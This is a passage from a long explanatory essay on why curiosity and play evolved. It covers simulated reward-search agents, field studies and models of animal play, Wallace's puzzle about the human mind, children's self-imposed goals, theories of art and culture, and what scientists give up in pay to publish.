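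The closest recent follow-up to the boxes experiment is Metoyer (2026), *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*. Metoyer gave agents four needs: to see new views, to pick things up, to drop things, and to open or close doors or boxes. The search set how much each need counted, how far one event relieved it, and how fast it came back. In the winning reward function, picking up, dropping and opening were each rewarded only once per attempt, and only the need for new views returned. Metoyer then tested the function on a puzzle not used in the search. Its agents averaged a success rate of 46 per cent over training, compared with 6 per cent for agents with a standard novelty bonus and less than 1 per cent for agents rewarded only for solving the puzzle. A reward function that Metoyer had designed by hand, with the right key and the right door built in, reached 77 per cent. General drives helped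 on an unfamiliar task, but less than a reward designed for that task.

Metoyer next added an action that satisfied all four needs at once and had no other effect. Agents with the winning function had solved one puzzle 83 per cent of the time on average, but with the new action available their success rate fell to 14 per cent, lower than that of agents with no drives. The action had been absent from the search, so no candidate had lost fitness by being vulnerable to it. In Metoyer's words, a selection environment "can only select against failures it contains." The same applies to the 54,000 functions in the boxes world, none of which was tested with a box that would stay empty permanently.

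All of these worlds also leave out most of the disadvantages of exploring. A box-opening agent loses a step when it opens an empty box, but it cannot starve or be caught by a predator on the way to the other corner. Adding such dangers would lower the best strength for the drive, to zero if they were severe enough. The simulations show that a reward for exploring can have a net benefit when an animal has much to learn and little time, but whether it does for real animals depends on how severe those dangers are.

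## Does play repay what it costs animals?

Sea lions catch young fur seals that are playing at the edge of the sea. Play also takes energy that a young animal could use to grow. House mice hardly ever play, but researchers have bred a strain that plays a great deal, so playfulness responds to selection. If play brought no benefit, selection should therefore reduce it. In some species, the benefits of play probably outweigh the danger and the energy it uses. In several field studies, animals that played more when young survived or bred better later, and rats that cannot play when young cope badly with other rats as adults. The evidence that play improves the particular skills it resembles is weaker, and the longest search for it in meerkats found none.

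### What play costs

In 1991 Robert Harcourt counted attacks by South American sea lions on young South American fur seals. Llamazares-Martín and Palagi report in *Playing on the Edge of the Sea* that 26 of the 102 attacks ended in a kill, and that 85 per cent of the kills happened while the pups were playing in tidal pools. Lynda Sharpe, a zoologist who studied play in wild meerkats, repeats the kill figures in a comment on *So you think you know why animals play* (2011), a post on her blog Mainly Mongoose, and adds that the pups spent only 6 per cent of their time playing.

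About 22 of the 26 pups (85 per cent) died during the 6 per cent of the time that pups spent playing, and four died during the other 94 per cent. The death rate during play was therefore (22/6) ÷ (4/94), or about 86 times the rate at other times (89 times without rounding to whole pups).

That ratio combines the danger of playing with the danger of the place where pups play. Sea lions hunt in the water, and a pup probably spends much of its other time resting or suckling ashore. A similar problem arises with Antarctic fur seals. According to *Risk exposure trade-offs in the ontogeny of sexual segregation*, mothers lead their pups from the beach to safer tussock grass, but the beach and the water offer the best chances to meet other pups and play. If pups enter the pools to play, play exposes them to all the danger there. If they would be there anyway, play adds only the danger of being distracted,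 and measuring that would require comparing playing pups with other pups in the same pool.

The sample is also small, so a few deaths would change the ratio a lot. If 20 of the 26 pups had been playing, it would be 52, and if 24 had been, it would be 188. Observers on the shore may see kills in shallow pools more easily than kills further out, which would inflate the ratio. The ratio also doesn't give the share of all pups that died while playing, which is what matters for selection. Play is clearly dangerous for these pups, but 86 is a rough figure.

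The energy used in play looks modest by comparison. According to Sharpe's summary, young mammals play for about 3 to 8 per cent of their time, and play takes about 1 per cent of the daily energy budget in white-tailed deer, 2 per cent in pronghorn, 2 to 3 per cent in rats and 4 to 9 per cent in cats. Still, pronghorn fawns would be 7 per cent larger at weaning if they put that energy into growth, and size can matter. In Natural History's *Meerkats At Play* (2007), Sharpe reports that meerkat pups bigger than their siblings become more efficient foragers and are more likely to become dominant and breed.

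Andreas Berghänel and colleagues found in 2015 that young Assamese macaques that did more locomotor play, such as running and leaping, grew more slowly. Males played more than females, and their growth slowed more. According to Pod Academy's *Play linked to sluggish growth in infant monkeys*, play continued even in seasons when food was short, so the monkeys were not just using up surplus energy. This is better evidence of play's effects than most correlations, because good health cannot explain it. Healthy, well-fed animals would be expected to play more and also grow faster.

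Play injures animals too. In Scientific American's *So You Think You Know Why Animals Play*, Sharpe lists bighorn lambs that impale themselves on cacti, elephant calves that get stuck in mud and ibex lambs that fall from cliffs. Cheetah cubs often show signs of pain after play fighting.

### What play might be for

Biologists have proposed more than 30 benefits of play. The oldest of the main explanations is practice. Karl Groos, a German scholar, argued at the end of the nineteenth century that play is an instinct for rehearsing adult behaviour. This fits the way young animals play, since lion cubs stalk and pounce and antelope fawns gallop. Researchers can test the explanation, because if it is right, animals that play more should become better at the adult behaviour.

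Marek Špinka and colleagues proposed in 2001 that play trains animals for the unexpected. On this view, a young animal deliberately puts itself off balance, by somersaulting or by letting a partner get the upper hand, and learns to recover its footing and composure while mistakes do little harm. This would explain why play is wilder and more varied than the behaviour it resembles. If the proposal is right, adults that played more when young should cope better with a fall or a fright, but a test of hunting or fighting skill might not detect this benefit.

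Other researchers think play builds the body and brain. *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests* (Weller, Turner and colleagues, 2020) traces how this idea changed. Its first supporters thought play strengthened muscles that animals seldom use but need for fighting or escape. Later ones noticed that play coincides with the period when muscle fibres specialise and the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement, forms its connections. Social play might also create bonds. If so, playmates should fight each other less, stay together longer and cooperate more.

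Burghardt, whose criteria for play the first section set out, has proposed a surplus resource theory that does not require such a benefit. A young mammal gets a reliable supply of milk, so it has spare energy and time, and it uses some of both for play. Play could therefore have begun as a by-product of this surplus and acquired uses later. But a harmful by-product should disappear unless something maintains it. *The practicality of practice* (Mallpress and Špinka, 2023) describes a simulation by Auerbach and colleagues that offers a partial answer. The simulated animals either foraged or rested, but a mutant type sometimes played instead of resting, which used energy without any direct benefit. The mutant type persisted in small numbers because the players depleted the shared food supply, which harmed the others. This could explain a little idle play, but hardly play as dangerous as the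 fur seals'.

These explanations do not exclude one another. A kitten could play because it has energy to spare, and learn something by doing so.

### What the field studies found

Tests have found little evidence that play improves hunting, the skill for which practice seems most obviously useful. Sharpe's article reviews several of them. Young grasshopper mice, which hunt insects, were no better at catching crickets if they had played more, and a test of coyote pups had the same result. One experimenter kept kittens from playing by fitting them with goggles that distorted their vision, and another compared cats that grew up with and without toys. Neither found any difference in how well the cats caught mice. Library Learning Space describes a 2020 study of captive Asian small-clawed otters, which juggle stones. The keenest jugglers were no better than the others at getting food out of a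 tennis ball or from under a screw-top lid.

Sharpe tested whether play improves fighting or strengthens social bonds in meerkats, small mongooses that live in groups of up to 50. Meerkats should benefit from both effects. One dominant pair produces about 80 per cent of a group's young, so a meerkat that wants to breed usually has to win that position by fighting. It also depends on its group to spot predators and help feed its pups. Sharpe followed 45 pups from eight litters, each from a different group in the Kalahari Desert, throughout their lives. She drew coloured rings on their tails each morning, because the tail was often the only part of a playing meerkat that she could see.

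Sharpe (2005), in *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)*, reports no benefit from play on any of her measures of social bonds. Pups compete to stand near the adults that hand out food, so she recorded every time another pup came within a metre of the one she was watching and whether either attacked. Playful pups were as aggressive as the rest, and a pair was just as likely to fight in the ten minutes after a game as at other times. She also counted how often each animal later fed pups, babysat, stood guard and cleared debris from burrows, and noted when each one left its group and with whom. Playful animals did not help more or stay longer, and they did not leave with their favourite playmates.

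Play did not help with fighting either. Meerkats that won dominance had played no more often as pups than the littermates they defeated, and had won no more of their play fights. Sharpe concluded that if meerkats, which have so much to gain, do not use play for these purposes, other mammals are unlikely to.

That goes too far, because all of her pups played, even though one played twice as much as some of its littermates. If a young animal needs only a modest amount of play and every pup gets it, comparing pups that played a lot with pups that played less won't reveal the benefit of that amount, however important it is. The results are strong evidence against the idea that more play makes meerkats better fighters or closer friends, but they don't show what would happen to a meerkat that never played.

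Findings differ in other species. Weller and colleagues found that yellow-bellied marmots that ranked higher in play as juveniles and yearlings tended to rank higher in real contests later. This does not show that play taught them anything, since a strong marmot may win at both ages. In one study of pigs, play fighting before weaning was associated with more victories in later contests among females but fewer among males.

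Weller and colleagues then asked whether play teaches pigs to judge an opponent. They counted play fights in litters of piglets, divided the animals at the median, and staged contests at eight weeks between 19 pairs of frequent players and 19 pairs of infrequent ones. A pig that can judge its opponent should give up sooner against a heavier one, so contests should be less taxing when the winner is heavier. A pig that knows only its own limit should fight until it reaches it, so contests should be more taxing when either the winner or the loser is heavier. The researchers expected frequent players to judge their opponents, but the frequent players' contests fitted the second pattern, and those of infrequent players fitted neither. Play may therefore teach a pig its own strength, a benefit that counting victories could miss.

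A striking positive result comes from Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia. Adult males work in pairs or trios, coordinating their movements to keep a female with them for anything from hours to weeks. Juveniles play at this, taking turns in the male and female roles. *Juvenile social play predicts adult reproductive success in male bottlenose dolphins*, by Holmes and colleagues, drew on 32 years of records and found that males that had spent more time in the male role as juveniles fathered more calves as adults. To learn how juveniles play, the team watched individual males for hours at a time, several times each over two years, and recorded their calls. Males in this population mature only at 12 to 15 years old, so the team linked play to later breeding using observations of juvenile males from 1998 to 2003 and genetic paternity tests covering up to 22 years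 for each male.

Several details suggest that this play is practice. Juvenile males with strong bonds, who are likely to become allies, were more likely to synchronise their movements in play. They also made the popping sounds with which adult males tell a female to stay close, but with an erratic rhythm that adults have lost. Stephanie King, the senior author, said in a University of Bristol statement that animals that practise enough "will be more successful as adults". The data do not establish this. According to Popular Science's *Young dolphins mimic sex as part of play*, the proportion of time a juvenile spent in the male role predicted paternity. A larger or better-connected juvenile might get that role more often and also father more calves later. The result also doesn't account for any deaths that play contributed to. Holmes told Smaglik, in *Dolphins Who Practice Courtship When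 Young Reproduce More as Adults*, that many juveniles the team studies die before adulthood, and a comparison of adult fathers leaves them out.

Studies of survival avoid that problem. Robert and Johanna Fagen followed wild brown bears in North America for years. *The Role of Play in the Social Development of Grey Seal* reports that cubs that played more in their first summer were more likely to survive their first year, and Sharpe reports that playful cubs were also more likely to reach independence. Playful feral foals are more likely to reach their first birthday. Belding's ground squirrels that play more as pups balance better on a horizontal stick, and the females raise more young in their first breeding season.

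### Why healthy animals confuse the picture

All these correlations could arise without play doing any good. A cub with a well-fed mother has more energy for play and a better chance of surviving the winter. The same goes for a dolphin or a squirrel with good genes or few parasites. *Movement patterns and activity levels are shaped by the neonatal environment* describes a similar problem in Antarctic fur seals. Pups that died had been much less active than the survivors, but the researchers suspected that poor condition had made them inactive. Some had starved, and predators may find a starving pup easier to catch.

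The bear study deals with this objection better than the others because it controlled for the condition of the cub and its mother and for the food available. That makes it the best field evidence that play helps animals survive. It still cannot exclude unmeasured causes, such as a mild infection that makes a cub listless in July and kills it in October.

Kunz, Falkner and colleagues (2024) note in *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context* that social play rises and falls with the food supply in howler monkeys and squirrel monkeys. Sharpe's meerkats also adjusted how much they played to how much energy they took in. In the wild, though, the animals with the most food may also have the best mothers or territories. A provisioning experiment separates food from these advantages by giving extra food to animals picked at random. If they play more than the others, energy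 limits play, as the surplus resource theory predicts. That result would also confirm that differences in food could produce a false link between play and survival.

Giving animals extra food cannot show that play is useful, because food improves survival by itself. To test play's usefulness, an experimenter has to change how much animals play while keeping their food the same, which is hard. Sharpe points out that even in captivity, researchers cannot stop young mammals from playing without disrupting the rest of their lives.

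Experiments on laboratory rats come closest to showing that play has lasting benefits. A rat that grows up alone, or with companions drugged so that they will not play, becomes an adult that attacks or flees when a social encounter turns tense. An isolated rat that gets an hour of play a day turns out normal. Drugged companions provide company without play, which helps separate the effects of the two, though the drugged rats are also unusual companions in other ways. The finding that an hour a day is enough for rats also supports the idea that animals may need only a modest amount of play, which would explain why differences in how much Sharpe's pups played did not affect their lives.

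Other rat experiments suggest that play helps the brain develop. Young rats that grow up with companions and interesting objects develop a heavier cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain, and learn faster. Stimulation and excitement alone did not produce the growth. The rats had to interact with something, and play had the largest effect. In 2005 Sharpe concluded that growth of the cortex was the most likely function of play. In a later article for Scientific American, she favoured the idea that play tunes the response to stress, because play activates the same chemical pathways as stress, and mild stress early in life helps an animal recover faster from a fright later. The evidence for both ideas comes mainly from rats, which are unusually playful.

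### When inferior practice is worth it

Even if play teaches an animal something, the animal could usually learn more by doing the activity for real, and would get a meal as well. Mallpress and Špinka built a mathematical model to find out when play would still be worth choosing.

Their animal has 200 periods of spare time between the age when it can move about freely and sexual maturity. In each period it forages, plays or rests. It has an energy reserve, x, and a level of ability, a, which runs from 0 to 100. It dies if its reserve falls to zero, and it can breed only if the reserve is at least 150 at the end. For the first 50 periods its mother adds 3 units of energy with probability 0.7. These are the basic values:

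| | Foraging | Playing | Resting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Food gained | 5, with probability 0.7 | none | none |
| Chance of death from a predator | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Chance of gaining a point of ability | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |

Play uses more energy than foraging, brings in no food and teaches less. Its only advantage is safety. The researchers find the best choice by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last period. Once the value of every possible state in the next period is known, the value of each action now follows. After weaning, for example, the value of playing is

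U<sub>play</sub>(x, a, t) = (1 − 0.0002) × [0.5 × U\*(x − 3, a + 1, t + 1) + 0.5 × U\*(x − 3, a, t + 1)]

Here U\* is the value of a state if the animal chooses the best action from then on. The bracket averages over the two possible outcomes for the animal's ability, and the factor in front is its chance of surviving the period. The same calculation gives the values of foraging and resting, and the animal takes the action with the highest value.

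In the first version, ability protects the animal from predators while it forages, as agility might protect a gazelle. The risk of being killed falls steadily from 0.005 per period of foraging for a novice to 0.0002 for an expert. A rough calculation, which uses averages and ignores runs of bad luck, shows how play can improve survival for an animal that starts with 100 units of energy. If the animal forages for the 50 periods of milk, it needs only about 8 more periods of foraging afterwards, but it has done most of its foraging as a novice. Its chance of surviving to maturity is about 79 per cent. If it plays for those 50 periods, it has only 55 units left and must forage for about 98 of the remaining 150 periods. But it begins that foraging with 25 points of ability and gains more with practice, so its chance of survival is slightly higher, at about 81 per cent. Resting through the milk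 period gives about 79 per cent, since the animal saves energy but learns nothing.

In the full model, play fills all the animals' spare time until weaning and then drops steeply. Play takes up at least 5 per cent of spare time only if a novice's risk while foraging is at least 0.0012, six times the risk of playing.

When ability improves hunting success instead, as it might for a young cat, play depends on much narrower conditions. About 40 per cent of the animals play at any time early on, and almost none do after weaning. Play disappears if the mother provides too little food. It also disappears if a novice catches prey more than about one time in ten, because an animal that starts out as a moderately good hunter should hunt rather than play.

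In the remaining versions, the chance of breeding rises with ability, from 10 per cent at no ability to 90 per cent at the maximum. If foraging teaches nothing about courtship or fighting, animals play throughout their youth, even when play rarely improves ability. Mallpress and Špinka admit that this is not surprising, since play is then the only way to learn. If foraging teaches the relevant skills better than play does, as it might in wolves that hunt together, animals forage first and play later, when they have enough energy and can finish their training in safety. That result mostly disappears if energy above the threshold also improves breeding, because foraging then helps animals breed through both skills and energy.

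Harcourt's fur seals appear to conflict with the model, which usually needs play to be the safer activity. Pups in tidal pools seem to be in more danger than at almost any other time. But the relevant comparison is with hunting at sea, which the pups have yet to learn and whose risk the 86-fold ratio does not include. If play is more dangerous than hunting too, it would have to teach the pups something they cannot learn any other way. In the version of the model where only play improves ability, play persisted at every level of risk that Mallpress and Špinka tried, up to 0.06 per period, 30 times the risk of foraging.

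The model assumes that play teaches and works out when that learning would be enough, so it isn't evidence that play teaches. The activity in the model doesn't have to be play, either. An animal could use the same safe periods to repeat one useful movement, as an athlete does in training, and would probably learn it faster. Mallpress and Špinka can only speculate about why animals don't do this. Real prey and rivals resist, so varied practice may prepare an animal better than perfect repetition. Play may also train several abilities at once, including quick decisions and staying calm after a mishap. And it may lead an animal to try actions that no drill would include, some of which later solve a problem it hasn't faced before. For that last benefit, it hardly matters whether a particular game is useful, because the animal is learning what it can do with an object or a body.

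## How did these drives lead to science, art and games?

Humans take exploring and playing much further than other animals do. They prove theorems, paint, and spend years getting better at chess. This is partly because selection favoured curiosity and play for practical reasons and the drives continued past the point where they were useful, although science, art and games may still bring some reproductive benefit. Curiosity and play supply much of the motive for these activities, but they also require a mind that can apply its practical abilities to abstract subjects, and scientists and artists learn most of what they know from other people.

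### Wallace's puzzle

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, came to doubt that it could explain the human mind. In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), he started from the principle, which Darwin shared, that selection makes an animal only a little better than its competitors, enough to survive among them. It cannot enlarge an organ for a use that will arise later.

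Wallace then used the skull collections of his day to compare brains, and put the average volumes for apes, for the peoples he called savages and for Europeans in the ratio 10 to 26 to 32. He thought a forager's daily life took little more thought than a wolf needs to hunt in a pack or a fox needs to bury food. He believed some foragers could not add two and three without seeing the objects. He guessed that the gap in ability between such a person and a good mathematician was more than a thousand to one, although their brains were nearly the same size. He argued that selection should have given foragers a brain only slightly better than an ape's, but they had one "very little inferior to that of a philosopher."

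He found the same surplus in people's capacity for geometry, feeling for art and singing voice, which he believed foragers used only for a kind of howling. Since people seemed to have these abilities long before they had any use for them, he concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution, as a breeder guides the evolution of cattle.

Wallace was wrong about how foragers think, and his ranking of races by skull size has no scientific standing. But correcting him makes the puzzle harder, because a child from any foraging society can learn algebra at school. If all peoples share that ability, it probably existed before they began to separate, tens of thousands of years before anyone wrote an equation. Natural selection cannot have favoured people for their skill at algebra before algebra existed.

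Wallace's conclusion still does not follow, because an organ that selection shaped for one task can usually do others. He thought that the human hand, like the brain, was better than early people needed. But fingers that can shape a flint can also play a piano, and we don't need a guiding intelligence to explain that. We do need to explain how people used their reasoning before algebra existed, and how they then applied it to algebra.

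### From hunting to algebra

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, takes up both questions in *The cognitive niche* (2010). He begins by arguing that foraging is much harder than Wallace thought. Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that has evolved ways to keep it. Prey animals run or hide, and plants make poisons. Over many generations, predators evolve better weapons, plant-eaters evolve better livers, and their victims evolve better defences. Humans have an advantage because they can invent a trap, or a way to remove a poison, within one lifetime, while their prey can respond only by evolving. The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore called this way of making a living the cognitive niche.

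Pinker's example is an armadillo hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. Armadillos live in long burrows with several entrances. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by the insects at its mouth and smoked it with slow-burning crust from old termite nests. They watched where the smoke came out to find the other entrances, then sealed them. After they had dug several holes without finding the animal, one man tied a knot in the end of a vine, pushed it as far down the burrow as it would go and twirled it. The others listened with their ears to the ground, dug where they heard the knot, and found the armadillo.

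Skill like this takes a long time to acquire. Pinker cites data on hunter-gatherers showing that men produce less food than they eat until they are 18. Their output peaks at 32 and stays high until 45. So hunter-gatherers had plenty of use for a brain far more capable than an ape's.

That explains hunting but not algebra. Pinker then argues that the gap is smaller than Wallace supposed, because abstract reasoning does not come easily to people. In most times and places they have counted "one, two, many" and estimated anything larger. Without teaching, their ideas about physics resemble the medieval belief that a moving object carries a force inside it. But some people invented modern mathematics and science, and others can learn them, so this ability still needs explaining.

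Pinker finds an answer in metaphor. English speakers say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, an inheritance went to Fred, a light went from green to red, and a meeting went from three o'clock to four. Only the messenger moves through space. The other sentences use the language of movement for ownership, change and time. The metaphor is useful because some of the logic carries over. If something moves from X to Y, it is now at Y and was not there before, and if Michael gives something to Lisa, she owns it now and did not before. Reasoning about force carries over to reasoning about causes in a similar way. If Rose had not forced the door, it would still be shut, and if she had not forced Sadie to go, Sadie would have stayed.

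Pinker regards space and force as the basic elements of scientific thinking. Position in space corresponds to the value of a variable, and force corresponds to whatever changes that value. People can also build complicated ideas from simple ones, as they build sentences from words. Someone who can reason about space and force, see that a new subject has the same structure, and combine the results has the abilities science requires.

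Pinker offers several reasons to doubt that these expressions are set phrases that speakers memorise without thinking of movement. Small children make up metaphors they cannot have heard, as in "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?" Simple spatial tasks also interfere with people's thinking about time. Some of the ability may be older than language. According to *Metaphors*, a study of how metaphor evolved, irrelevant differences in space influenced rhesus monkeys' judgments of time, and vice versa. Monkeys have not produced mathematics, so if Pinker is right, much of the difference between monkeys and humans must lie in language and in combining ideas.

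The evidence that people think in this way is fairly good. The evidence that science grew out of it is less direct, and comes mainly from the history of science and from how students learn. Pinker also explains the ability but not the motive. A forager who could apply spatial reasoning to numbers would still need a reason to try, since it would have no obvious benefit.

### Goals that nobody needs

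Children's play may show where the motive comes from, because children often make a task harder than it has to be, for example by crossing a room without touching the floor or going down a slide backwards. *Not Playing by the Rules* (Chu and Schulz, 2023) tested whether children regularly do this when they play.

In one experiment, 38 children aged four and five each visited two rooms. In one, they could take a pencil from a cup on a low desk, or reach or jump for a pencil stuck to the wall. In the other, a box of stickers sat at the centre of a spiral path marked on the carpet. The experimenter asked each child to help by fetching the object in one room, and to play a game of getting it in the other. Thirty-one of the 38 did it the easy way when helping, but 25 went to extra trouble when playing. One child walked the spiral backwards, and another went round it five times.

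Chu and Schulz call the children's behavior conditionally rational, meaning that the children chose a needless difficulty and then dealt with it efficiently. Every child who wanted a pencil from the wall reached straight up for it, and of the 12 who did not run directly to the stickers, 11 kept to the spiral.

The effect was clear for the stickers, where 12 of 19 children took the long way when playing and none did when helping. It was weaker for the pencils, because 7 of 19 helpers also chose the wall.

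Chu and Schulz then hid a ball either in a single drawer or in one of twelve others. In a similar task, they hid a musical button on a toy with two buttons or a toy with eight. Children aged four and five usually searched the smaller set first when they needed the object. When the experimenter offered a game of hide-and-seek, 60 per cent of them chose the larger set, and 75 per cent did so in a repeat of the experiment. Most knew that the smaller set was easier, including most of those who chose the larger one. Three-year-olds mostly chose the larger set both when they needed the object and when they were playing.

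A simpler explanation for the drawers is that hide-and-seek with one drawer is hardly a game, so a child who wants the fun to last would choose twelve. The experimenters had also told the children to play, so the results may partly reflect what children think the word means. Chu and Schulz acknowledge this but doubt that it matters much, because nobody told the children which difficulty to choose. The spiral is better evidence, because children gained nothing from walking round it except the walk itself.

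Chu and Schulz suggest that the reward of such play lies in thinking rather than in learning. A child who walks round a spiral learns nothing about stickers, but has set a problem and solved it. Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2024), in *In praise of folly*, argue that even foolish or unachievable goals help people think, because a goal contains information that organises the search for a plan. For example, "Cross the dining room without touching the floor" rules out most routes, draws attention to the chairs and gives a child a way to test every idea, whereas "Think of something new to do in the dining room" gives almost no guidance. Some of the ideas may later be useful for something else.

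Pointless goals may have a use. An animal that explores only where it expects to learn something will miss discoveries it had no reason to expect, and inventing odd problems can lead it to them by accident. This fits well with Samuelson and Swinkels's model, in which a liking for an act is most useful when its benefits are hard to foresee. The experiments show that children take on needless difficulties, but not that doing so makes them better thinkers. Chu and Schulz call their ideas about the larger role of play speculative. Testing those ideas would require following children who invent many goals and children who invent few, which would raise the same problems of interpretation as the research on playful bear cubs.

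Adults also take on unnecessary difficulties when they play games. A player of Go accepts rules that make it difficult to surround territory with stones, and then tries to do it as well as possible. A pure mathematician who asks which numbers have some unusual property does something similar. The answer sometimes turns out to be useful, but mathematicians seldom ask for that reason.

### How much of this is overshoot?

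The claim that science, art and games are an overshoot of curiosity and play combines four claims, and the evidence for them differs:

1. The drives are older than science, art and games.
2. Selection favoured the drives for other benefits, such as finding food and avoiding danger.
3. The drives are a main cause of science, art and games.
4. Science, art and games bring no fitness to the people who pursue them.

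The safest claim is that these drives are old. Monkeys and rats explore without reward, and babies investigate surprising things before they can talk. Chu and Schulz review experiments in which eleven-month-olds saw one object seem to pass through a wall and another seem to float. The babies banged the first and dropped the second, as if testing what had surprised them. When an experimenter showed them that the wall had an archway, they lost their special interest in the object that had passed through it.

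The human habit of inventing goals may be more recent. Other animals also make play difficult for themselves, but only in ways close to how they normally move. Patas monkeys turn somersaults, while Diana monkeys, which move differently, do not. No monkey makes up a rule that it must cross a clearing without stepping on leaves. If the habit of inventing goals evolved among people who already made complicated tools and told each other stories, selection may have partly favoured those activities, a possibility that weakens the second claim.

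### Did selection favour art itself?

Several scholars think that art was useful to the people who made and enjoyed it. If so, it is not overshoot at all.

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, argued in 2001 that a mental ability works in two modes. In one it does its job, as when a person judges whether a stranger is lying. In the other it develops and improves. Activities in the second mode bring their benefits later, so people would not do them unless they enjoyed them for their own sake. Fiction lets a listener live through a betrayal or a feud without suffering one. This applies the practice theory of play to the imagination, and it explains why stories are full of danger, love and conflict rather than everyday events.

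In *On the Origin of Stories* (2009), the literary scholar Brian Boyd describes art as play with patterns. Sounds, shapes and plots hold attention because people crave patterns, and playing with them sharpens the ability to find patterns elsewhere. Art also draws a group's attention to the same thing, which may help its members cooperate.

In *The Mating Mind* (2000), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller instead proposed that art, music and wit evolved largely through courtship, like the peacock's tail. In his view, a good song is evidence of a good brain because a poor brain cannot easily produce one, and people who preferred clever partners had healthier children. *The evolution of language by sexual selection* makes a related case for language. Human intelligence seems to go far beyond what life on the savannah requires, and living there rather than in the forest hardly seems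 enough to explain the difference between people and chimpanzees. Mate choice can push a trait well past its practical use. Wallace rejected this explanation for the singing voice because, he said, the men he called savages never chose wives for their voices, but he did not consider how the women chose men.

Pinker is the best-known opponent of these theories about music. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), he called music "auditory cheesecake". People evolved tastes for sugar and fat, which were scarce, and cooks later made cheesecake as a concentrated way to satisfy them. On this view, music would be a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as understanding speech, picking out one sound among many, reading emotion in a voice and controlling movement. Chu and Schulz mention a possible animal parallel in dolphins, which blow bubbles to trap fish and may keep blowing them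 when there are no fish.

People everywhere make music, but this does not show that music is an evolved adaptation, because people everywhere also cook, and cooking is an invention. Evidence of a benefit would help, but there is little. David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported in 2013 that people who had just read some literary fiction were better at judging emotions from photographs of eyes, but a larger replication in 2018 found no such effect. Reading a few pages of fiction is a poor test of what a childhood full of stories does, so the failed replication does not rule out Tooby and Cosmides's theory, though the theory still has little support.

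Miller's theory is easier to test. Daniel Nettle and Helen Clegg found in 2006 that serious poets and visual artists in Britain had more sexual partners than other people, as Miller would predict. But a person can have many partners and no children, and artists may have more partners because they live among people with more relaxed attitudes to sex.

Almost any human activity can be given a plausible use, so calling one an adaptation requires evidence of a benefit. Without that evidence, it is better to assume by default that music is a by-product, and so is pure mathematics, which nobody could have practised for most of human history. Storytelling is harder to classify because it needs only language, so it could easily be old enough for selection to have acted on it, and people clearly learn useful things from each other's stories.

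### Curiosity or copying?

There is another alternative to the claim that curiosity and play are a main cause. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their advantage less to individual cleverness than to cumulative culture, the knowledge that grows as each generation learns from the last and adds a little. Nobody could invent a kayak alone, but each builder copies earlier kayaks, and the improvements accumulate.

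In Henrich's account, curiosity can do harm. Bitter manioc, a staple root in the Amazon, contains compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in Colombia scrape, grate and wash it, separate the parts, boil the liquid, and leave the rest for two days before baking it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but it doesn't prevent slow poisoning, whose symptoms appear only after years. A woman who experimented by dropping the other steps would save hours of work and see no bad result at first, but her family would be better off if she did as her mother had done.

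Henrich has also modelled how skills accumulate. Most learners do slightly worse than the expert they copy, but occasionally one does better, by luck or insight, and the next generation copies that person. In a large population, someone will probably surpass the expert in each generation, so the skill improves, but in a small one it may decay because nobody does. Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians, isolated by rising seas, stopped making several kinds of tool their ancestors had made. Critics reply that the Tasmanians may have had less need of those tools, and archaeologists still disagree. But it is hard to dispute that inventions depend on how many people there are to learn from, as well as on how curious they are.

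Timing is the strongest argument for a cultural explanation. People have probably been about equally curious for tens of thousands of years, but for most of that time they had no written mathematics or experimental science. Roughly constant curiosity cannot by itself explain the sudden growth of science over the past four centuries. Writing, printing, instruments, universities and a larger population can explain much more of it. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* describes reading and mathematics as abilities that develop because people raise children in surroundings they have made rich in organised information. On this account, only small changes to an apelike mind, in social tolerance, attention and memory, started the process.

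Researchers who favour culture also explain the human mind differently from Pinker. He sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role, beyond "what we call 'history'", because the advantages of reasoning, cooperation and language are obvious enough. *The origins of human cumulative culture* instead proposes that foragers came to depend on skills learned from others, and that this dependence then selected for better ways to learn and work together. The armadillo hunt fits both views, as Pinker acknowledges that the hunters inherited some of their methods and improvised others. The termite crust looks like a tradition, and the knotted vine could be one man's idea.

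Curiosity still matters in a culture that mostly copies. Someone had to try a new kayak before others could copy it, and people usually have to want to learn a subject to learn it well. Chu and colleagues add that a plan can spread without the motive that produced it. One person may work something out for fun, and many others may use it for profit. Culture also supplies prior knowledge, and Ady and colleagues argue that nobody can be curious about anything in particular without it. Curiosity is therefore probably a necessary cause of science and games, but it does not explain why they arose when and where they did, and copying accounts for most of their content.

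Other motives also matter. Scientists want jobs and reputations, painters have worked for patrons, and chess players like to win. It is hard to measure how much of the activity comes from curiosity, but economists have estimated what some people will pay to do science.

### What science costs the scientist

The economist Scott Stern noticed that young biologists often have several job offers at once, some from firms that let researchers publish and some from firms that do not. Comparing salaries across scientists is misleading, because the best scientists get offers that both pay more and allow publishing. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, therefore compared offers made to the same person and found that firms that allowed publishing paid on average about 25 per cent less. The gap appears only in comparisons within each person, as one would expect if differences in ability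 hide it.

A job that allows publishing also builds a reputation that can raise a scientist's later earnings, so curiosity doesn't account for all of the 25 per cent. *The Price of Silence* separates these motives better. It asked 1,400 junior life scientists how much more a job in industry would have to pay if it forbade publishing. Some would have given up publishing for nothing. Those who valued it mainly for its help in the job market asked for less compensation than those who valued it as a way to advance knowledge. The second group comes closest to giving up pay out of curiosity, though people can also want to advance knowledge to help patients.

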